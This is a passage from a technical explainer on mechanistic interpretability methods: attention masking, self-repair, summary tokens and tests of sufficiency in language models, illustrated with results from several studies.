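Masking selected heads can block both routes at their last step. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the relay heads at the final colon from reading any text, the model kept only 7.8 per cent of its answers. It kept 99.8 per cent when they did the same to 16 random heads in the same layers. The mask hides the shape word and the seven later tokens, but also the rest of the text, including the instruction to answer with a letter. This may explain why the 7.8 per cent is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The comparison with random heads shows that masking 16 heads does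 little harm in general, but it doesn't show that the relay heads carry only the pointer.

When a model uses a bypass route, it can look as if replacement heads have taken over. At the final colon, a group of 32 "gaze heads" follows the pointer back to the image and reads the letter there. When Gandikota and colleagues hid the image from these heads, the model kept 88.2 per cent of its answers. They searched all 1,152 heads for replacements, but no set they tried redirected the answer in more than 5.6 per cent of cases, compared with 74.0 per cent for the gaze heads in the normal model.

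This happened because the tokens between the shape word and the final colon already carried information about the letter from the image, and the final colon could get it from them. Hiding the image from those tokens alone left 96.4 per cent of the answers intact, but hiding it from the gaze heads as well left only 2.6 per cent, about what guessing among the 21 letters in use would give.

### Self-repair

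In other experiments, later components do change their output when an earlier one is missing, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested for it in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured how much each attention layer added directly to the score of the most likely token, then replaced that layer's output with its output from other prompts. For most layers, the score fell by less than the layer had added, though one would expect it to fall by at least that much.

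After the ablation, a later attention layer added more to the top token's score, and late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributed 3 logits would lower the score by only 0.9, and the answer to an easy question would stay the same. McGrath and colleagues' model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of teaching models to do so.

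In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the score rose after they removed a helpful head.

Part of the repair came from a step that involves no heads or MLPs. Before the model turns its final state into scores, it divides the state by a number S, which is proportional to the state's length. Removing a head often makes the state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If the head added D to a token's score z and the replacement adds nothing, the score changes by

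(S/S′ − 1)z − (S/S′)D

Suppose z = 10, D = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02. Removing the head's direct contribution leaves 9.5, which rescaling raises to 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution. Of the ablations they tested, zeroing a head changed S most. A masked head still returns a weighted average, so masking may change S less. An experimenter can check this by comparing S with and without the mask.

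Newer studies disagree about whether the components that compensate for damage are inactive until it occurs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to choose between two names. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing them lowers the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads raise their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

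Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on each component of the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely idle backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore measure the damage from removing each of the other heads, both before and after removing the main heads, and rank those heads by the increase. This ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking from the intact model. When they held their eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond, the right name's lead fell by a further 0.90 logits.

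The method worked less well on other prompts and groups of heads. Its rankings agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. The method also finds backups only for a set of components the experimenter already knows.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the repair is no reaction at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and changed one or two neurons that account for over half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither verdict, to −1, its value for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component then followed a straight line:

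contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's average contribution when λ is 0, and γ is a constant. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the signal in the normal run. Suppose own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component then lowers the right answer's score by 2 in the normal run and by only 0.5 when the signal is gone. If the signal adds 3 to the score, removing it lowers the score by a net 1.5. The contribution of a component that switched on only after a loss would stay level at first and then bend upwards.

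Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions well at two others. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten name-copying heads they could test also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling of the final state explained at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked. Rushing and Nanda's estimate is far higher, but they altered the signal differently and measured a different share.

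The evidence for a standing counterweight is good on this task, but it covers only true-or-false verdicts at one position, and the components came from a list chosen because their weights favour words such as "true" or "wrong". Gong and colleagues' backups also contributed 0.57 logits before any removal, so they were already partly active. A mask will understate what the model took from the summary token whether the model has a counterweight or a backup. A counterweight can be found in the normal run, but an idle backup appears only while the mask is on.

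The same comparison is possible for attention knockout, with the mask replacing the removed heads. The experimenter measures the effect of removing each later head at the output positions, with and without the mask. In a model with 1,024 heads, this takes about 2,050 runs per prompt. It is rarely the first test to try, because blocking the other routes takes less compute and self-repair is usually partial, so the logit difference will often drop even when accuracy does not.

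### What to do after a null result

A null result is worth pursuing only if the confidence interval excludes an effect large enough to matter. The next step is to block the other routes one after another, with a matching control token each time. The table shows a hypothetical example for one summary token. The logit difference is 4.0 in the normal run and 0.2 when an unrelated text replaces the sources.

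| What the mask does | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Hides the summary token from the output positions, layers 10–20 | 3.9 |
| Hides it from the output positions in all layers | 3.8 |
| Hides it from every later token in all layers | 3.5 |
| Hides it and the sources from every token after it | 0.3 |
| Hides only the sources from every token after it | 3.2 |
| Hides both, but lets the output positions read the summary token | 2.6 |

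Masking attention to the summary token in all layers also closes the routes through layers before and after the first window. If a drop appears now, the first window was in the wrong place or too narrow, and a sweep can find the layers where the model reads the token. In the example, almost nothing changes.

Hiding the summary token from every later token stops the tokens in between from relaying its information to the output positions. If performance then drops, something after the summary token uses it, but the output positions may not read it directly. To test whether they do, the experimenter keeps the summary token hidden from the tokens in between and switches only the output positions' attention to it on and off. This comparison revealed a difference of 65 points in Qwen3-VL-8B.

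If masking the summary token changes nothing, the sources can be masked as well. In the example, the score then collapses, so it depends on the text, which the model had been reading from the sources. The last two rows each reopen one route. The score is 3.2 with only the summary token available and 2.6 with only its direct edge to the output positions.

The final row shows that the output positions can read the summary token directly, but they may not do so when the sources are visible. A better test leaves all attention unmasked and replaces the value vector on the edge from the output positions to the summary token with one from a prompt that has a different answer. If the model then gives that other answer, it uses this edge, as the relay heads use the edge to the shape word.

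If the score stays high with both the summary token and the sources masked, other tokens may hold copies of the information. These are likely to be the tokens between the sources and the summary token, such as the last words of a reasoning trace, so the mask should cover them too. If the score still doesn't drop, the experimenter should replace the source text. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that text.

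**Shortening the prompt** removes most of the relays between the summary token and the output without a mask. This helps when there are a hundred tokens in between, because masking them all can do a lot of general damage. Cutting the instructions after the summary token is safer than moving them in front of it, where the token could read them and might gather different information. The model also has to do the task about as well as before. If masking attention to the summary token lowers performance with the short prompt, the output positions can read the token directly. Repeating the swap or the mask on all later tokens with the long prompt shows whether the token matters there too.

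## What a drop in performance shows about the token

Suppose an experimenter masks attention from the output positions to the newline after a model's answer in certain layers, and the model's stated confidence becomes much less accurate. Suppose also that masking control tokens has almost no effect, and that the drop appears again on new prompts. These results support the claim that the output depends on attention to the newline in those layers. They don't establish that the newline stores the model's confidence, because it might instead be absorbing spare attention, marking where the answer ends, or helping the output positions find the answer elsewhere in the prompt.

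### Four claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The output depends on this edge at these layers | Mask the edge, and mask control tokens in the same way | The summary token causes a clearly larger drop |
| It depends on what the token holds about this prompt | Keep the attention weights and replace the value with its mean over many prompts | The score drops again |
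| It depends on the information named in the hypothesis | Replace the value with one from a prompt that differs only in that information | The answer changes to fit the other prompt |
| The token alone is enough | Let later positions read only the token, themselves and a sink | The score stays near its normal level |

If the score drops under mean replacement, the missing information probably differs between prompts. That information could be the wording or topic of the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. Swapping states between two prompts can distinguish these possibilities only if the prompts are alike in wording and topic. McGrath and colleagues note that researchers who take replacement states from other inputs can choose those inputs to control for such properties. The confidence swaps in Gemma 3 27B partly met this standard, because they were compared with swaps between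 trials of equal confidence.

Sufficiency needs its own test whatever the mask shows, because a token can be enough without being necessary, or necessary without being enough.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of trained summary tokens matters. Its models reason in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and then hide the block from all later tokens. In one condition, the researchers kept the text of every summary but recomputed its states without the block. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent. Since the text was the same, the original states must have supplied something that the words did not.

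Kontonis and colleagues tested what the states can hold by inserting a random five-digit passcode into a block. A probe recovered 60 to 70 per cent of the digits from the states of that block's summary, and 23 to 27 per cent from those of the next summary, which could not attend to the block. It recovered 10 per cent, the rate expected by chance, from a summary written before the passcode appeared. The states evidently contain details of the block that the summary's text leaves out. But the passcode had no use in the problem, so the probe doesn't show what content accounts for the 15-point drop. Finding that out would require changing one intermediate result in a block and checking whether later steps used the changed value.

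### Tokens that steer attention without storing the answer

He and colleagues found tokens that a model needs even though they hold almost none of the information in the answer. They placed the names of 100 well-known people in five short prompts and asked Qwen3-8B-Base to repeat the name. Half of the names were one token long ("Einstein") and half were two ("Emily Dickinson"). One prompt introduces the person as a friend and asks for the friend's name. Another lists the name with an apple, a mouse and a flute, and asks which is a person's name.

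The researchers sorted the model's answers into five groups: the exact name, another form of the same person's name, a different name, no name, and malformed text. The context tokens in the table are every prompt token except the name. He and colleagues removed attention by zeroing weights after the softmax.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Context tokens cannot read the name | Almost half of the answers use another form of the name; in two prompts, many give a wrong name or none |
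| The same, with the last position's attention to the name restored (those two prompts) | Almost all answers identify the right person |
| The same, but context tokens can read the name in two layers (those two prompts) | Exact copying improves substantially |
| The last position cannot read the name, but context tokens can | Almost all answers give a wrong name or none |

When the context tokens could not read the name, the model often failed to copy it, even though the last position could still read it. The model answered "George" instead of "Orwell", and "Mouse" instead of "Nobel" in a list prompt. In the friend and list prompts, the last position gave the name much less attention in late layers than it normally did. Restoring those attention weights to their normal values fixed nearly all the wrong answers, so the context tokens had been causing the last position to attend to the name.

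They needed very little access to do this. He and colleagues let them read the name in only two of the model's 36 layers at a time (5–6, 12–13 or 19–20). Each pair raised the rate of exact copying in both prompts, and the earliest pair appeared to help most.

The last row of the table shows a test of whether the context tokens store the name. The context tokens could read the name as usual, and the last position could read the context tokens, but this was rarely enough for the model to produce the name. So the last position takes the name from the name's own tokens, and the context tokens help it find those tokens.

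Steering doesn't explain everything, however. In the other three prompts, attention to the name hardly changed, but the model still gave some names in another form, such as "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". The context tokens may supply information about the exact wording, which is useful only together with the name.

He and colleagues report one exception. When they added a fitting description after the name, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein", the model produced more correct names without reading the name directly. Wrong descriptions did not help, and "a human" helped very little. They conclude that a fitting description can store the name. But the model might instead guess "Einstein" from "a physicist", which would also explain why wrong descriptions did not help. To rule out guessing, they would have to block the description's attention to the name as well and count how many correct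 answers remain.

The same could happen with a summary token. If masking it causes a drop, the experimenter should check whether the output positions also give less attention to the source tokens. If they do, the experimenter can restore those attention weights while keeping the summary token masked. If the model then answers correctly, the summary token was directing attention to the sources. If it doesn't, the output more likely depends on content that the summary token supplies. The shape word in Qwen3-VL-8B is an intermediate case, since it holds the location of a letter but not the letter.

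Heavy attention to a token doesn't show that the token stores information either. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) examined tokens that receive much of the text's attention to an image in Chameleon-7B and Emu3. For each token, it measured how well similarities between the token's states across images matched the images' categories. The end-of-image token scored above 0.4 in Chameleon-7B and above 0.25 in Emu3, but several other heavily attended tokens scored near zero.

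### Testing whether a token is enough

The most direct test of sufficiency lets the output positions read only the summary token and a sink, and stops the tokens in between from reading the sources. Most published tests leave a group of tokens readable rather than one. *What's in the Image?* (2024) stopped a vision-language model's generated tokens from reading the image. The model could still name the main objects and some of their positions, using what the prompt's text tokens had gathered. When the generated tokens could read the image but the text tokens could not, the answers broke down. The text tokens are therefore both sufficient and necessary for a rough description.

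Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, let a model write out its reasoning and then stopped the answer tokens from reading the question, though they could still read the reasoning and the answer options. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell only from 86.2 to 84.4 per cent. On the easier version of the test it rose from 92.2 to 93.4 per cent. The reasoning and the options are evidently enough to choose an answer.

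The words of the reasoning may be enough to produce the answer, or the answer tokens may also use information about the question held in the reasoning tokens' states. To test this, an experimenter can delete the question and recompute the states from the reasoning alone, much as Kontonis and colleagues did with their summaries. Wang and colleagues report lower accuracy with deletion than with the mask, which suggests that the states contribute information beyond the words.

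Copying the summary token's state from another prompt tests a weaker kind of sufficiency. If the answer follows the copied state, that state is enough to decide between two answers when the model can still attend to the rest of the prompt, but it may be useless without the rest. For example, a copied pointer to another panel changes the letter Qwen3-VL-8B outputs, but only because the model can still attend to the panels.

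He and colleagues tested which layers are sufficient by letting the last position read the name only within a chosen window of layers. For the layers before and after the window, they used a run with a meaningless substitute token. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of the network, but almost always did with 12-layer windows in the second half. These results exclude prompts that the model already got wrong when the context tokens could not read the name, so they describe the easier cases.

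### Mental arithmetic with two layers of reading

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted both layers and positions. They gave Llama-3-8B problems such as "42 + 20 − 15 =", which it answers in one token, and looked for the least exchange of information between tokens that still produced the right answers. Their restricted model works in three stages:

1. In layers 0 to 14, no token learns which other numbers are in the problem. The researchers replace each token's state after these layers with its average over many problems of the same type that have the same token at that position.
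2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token can read all the others. The others can read only themselves and the start marker.
3. From layer 17 to the end, the last token too can read only itself and the start marker.

The averages in the first stage keep general information, such as that the prompt is an addition problem. Mamidanna and colleagues always let every position read the start marker, because removing it ruined the model's performance. They then took the problems the full model had solved and counted how many it still got right under the restriction.

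| Problem | Full model correct | Of those, still correct |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% |
| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% |

The answers range from 0 to 999, so guessing can't explain these scores. For most problem types, two layers of reading are enough. The score for A − B + C may be low because the full model is unreliable on these problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which solves 97.7 per cent of them, kept 96.7 per cent of its correct answers under the same restriction.

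The model did not need to store the sum of A and B in a summary token at B before adding C. In the restricted model, the state at B contains nothing about A, so only the last token could combine the numbers. The full model may still compute a partial sum elsewhere, even though it can do without one.

The researchers tested whether the full model needs these layers by stopping its last token from reading any other token except the start marker, in one layer at a time. Performance dropped a lot on every type of problem when they blocked layer 15, and on all but two types when they blocked layer 16. The same few attention heads mattered in the full and restricted models, which makes it more likely that both work in the same way.

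How much reading is enough depends on the prompt and the model. With the same restriction, Llama-3-8B kept at least 90 per cent of its correct answers when the problem was written as a simple verbal question or instruction, but at most 2 per cent when it was written as a short story about cookies or a line of Python. The older models Pythia and GPT-J needed seven or eight layers of reading and still kept only 62 and 65 per cent of their correct answers on A + B.

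### Whether the masked model is simply confused

The model could always read the newline during training. Masking it may therefore produce internal states that never occurred in training, and performance may drop because of those states rather than because information is missing.

Mamidanna and colleagues have direct evidence that this can happen. When they replaced the averages with an ordinary mask in layers 0 to 14, so that each token could read only itself and the start marker, the model no longer got any of the problems right. Neither the averages nor the mask gives a token any information about the other numbers, so the lack of that information can't explain the failure. They suggest that the masked tokens had also lost the general information that they were part of an arithmetic problem. Someone who had used only the mask might have concluded that the numbers must reach one another's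 positions in the early layers.

A mismatch can lower accuracy even when it gives the model more to read. In *HybridThinker*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to compress each reasoning step into nine memory tokens and then hide the step. When they left every step readable for three further steps, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 62.9 to 57.7 per cent. A five-point drop after a mask change may therefore involve no loss of information.

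There are three common replies to this objection, and each deals with part of it.

Matched controls can show that the damage is specific to certain edges. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traced how vision-language models judge whether something is safe, using pairs of inputs with different verdicts. Blocking the 20 most important attention heads removed 33 to 59 per cent of the gap between the two verdicts, compared with 2 to 9 per cent for 20 random heads. The researchers chose the heads on half of the text pairs and tested them on the other half, so selection doesn't explain the difference.

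A control can also show that a drop is not specific to the hidden tokens. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) tested Ouro, a language model that passes a text through the same layers several times, on programs containing two chains of variable assignments. With three passes, Ouro could follow a chain for 17.1 lines. Hiding the other chain reduced this to 14.8, but hiding an equally large random set of lines reduced it to 14.1. The drop to 14.8 is therefore no evidence that the other chain matters in particular.

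Even if blocking random heads barely lowers performance, the drop from blocking important heads may come at least partly from putting later layers in an unfamiliar state, not just from removing information. The random heads may do so little on these inputs that blocking them hardly disturbs the model.

The kind of error is more informative than the drop itself. A confused model should write malformed text or guess, but Ouro made systematic errors when the other chain was hidden. On 24-line programs, it answered a two-choice question correctly 34 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Likewise, a confused model would be unlikely to write "J. R. R. Tolkien" when asked to copy "Tolkien". But renormalisation can also produce specific errors, so they do not prove that the masked token held the missing information.

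The strongest of the three replies is to show that swaps agree with the masking result. A swap blocks no attention, and it replaces the token's state with one that the model produced on a real prompt. If masking the token lowers the score and swapping its state changes the answer in the predicted direction, general disruption to the model is unlikely to explain both results.

A swap can still create an unfamiliar combination of states, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose a model's normal states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found that several common methods produce such unfamiliar states. These states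 are harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if they activate a part of the network that plays no role on normal inputs and happens to produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily researchers could detect such cases. They took four language models, added hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. The distance between a changed state and its nearest normal neighbours was a poor predictor of which successes depended on a hidden pathway. In a task with "he" and "she", it did worse than chance in every model.

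In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one method on one grammar task. That method searches for an effective change while avoiding the directions that normally carry the information. The risk is probably smaller for a plain swap, which involves no such search. However, checking for neurons outside their normal range can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within it.

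These replies make it less likely that confusion caused the drop. But the arithmetic result suggests that mean replacement is a better safeguard, because an average over prompts of the same kind keeps the background the model needs on all of them.

### Masking a trained model and training with a mask

Another way to make a mask familiar is to train the model with it. But training changes where the model puts information, so the result shows whether a model can learn to do without the masked edge, not whether the finished model was using it.

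Mu and colleagues trained a model with a mask that blocked later tokens from attending to the prompt directly, and showed that a few "gist tokens" can hold the prompt's content. This is not evidence that an ordinary model stores anything at a newline, because nothing in its training stopped it from reading the earlier text directly.

Liu and colleagues found signs that letting a model read reasoning steps directly keeps it from learning to use its memory tokens. A model that could read recent steps in every training example later reread the question repeatedly and took longer to finish. Hiding some steps during training while leaving others readable raised average accuracy from 66.9 to 68.8 per cent and cut total running time by about a third.

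A model may also need training before it can work under a mask. Kontonis and colleagues report that a model trained to write summaries with full attention could not benefit from hiding the reasoning blocks afterwards, so they had to add a round of training with the mask. The models in the question-masking experiment worked without such training, perhaps because the answer tokens could get the information from the written reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, training raised accuracy under the mask by only 2.4 points.

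If a model was trained with an attention mask, the experimenter should add the knockout to that mask, because removing the original mask can itself lower performance. A drop in such a model is also less informative if gist tokens are the only route from the prompt to the output. Masking them removes all the prompt information available to the output positions, so the size of the drop measures how much the task depends on the prompt. To learn what a particular gist token holds, the experimenter has to swap its state.

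Training can also make masks familiar to a model without forcing information into one place. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes models on inputs with masked tokens, then gradually masks the tokens that some method ranks as important. The ranking counts as faithful only if performance falls further than it does when random tokens are masked. The paper masks input tokens, but an experimenter could fine-tune a model with randomly cut attention edges in the same way. Later knockouts would then be less likely to lower performance just because they were unfamiliar, though the results would apply to the fine-tuned model and not necessarily to the original.
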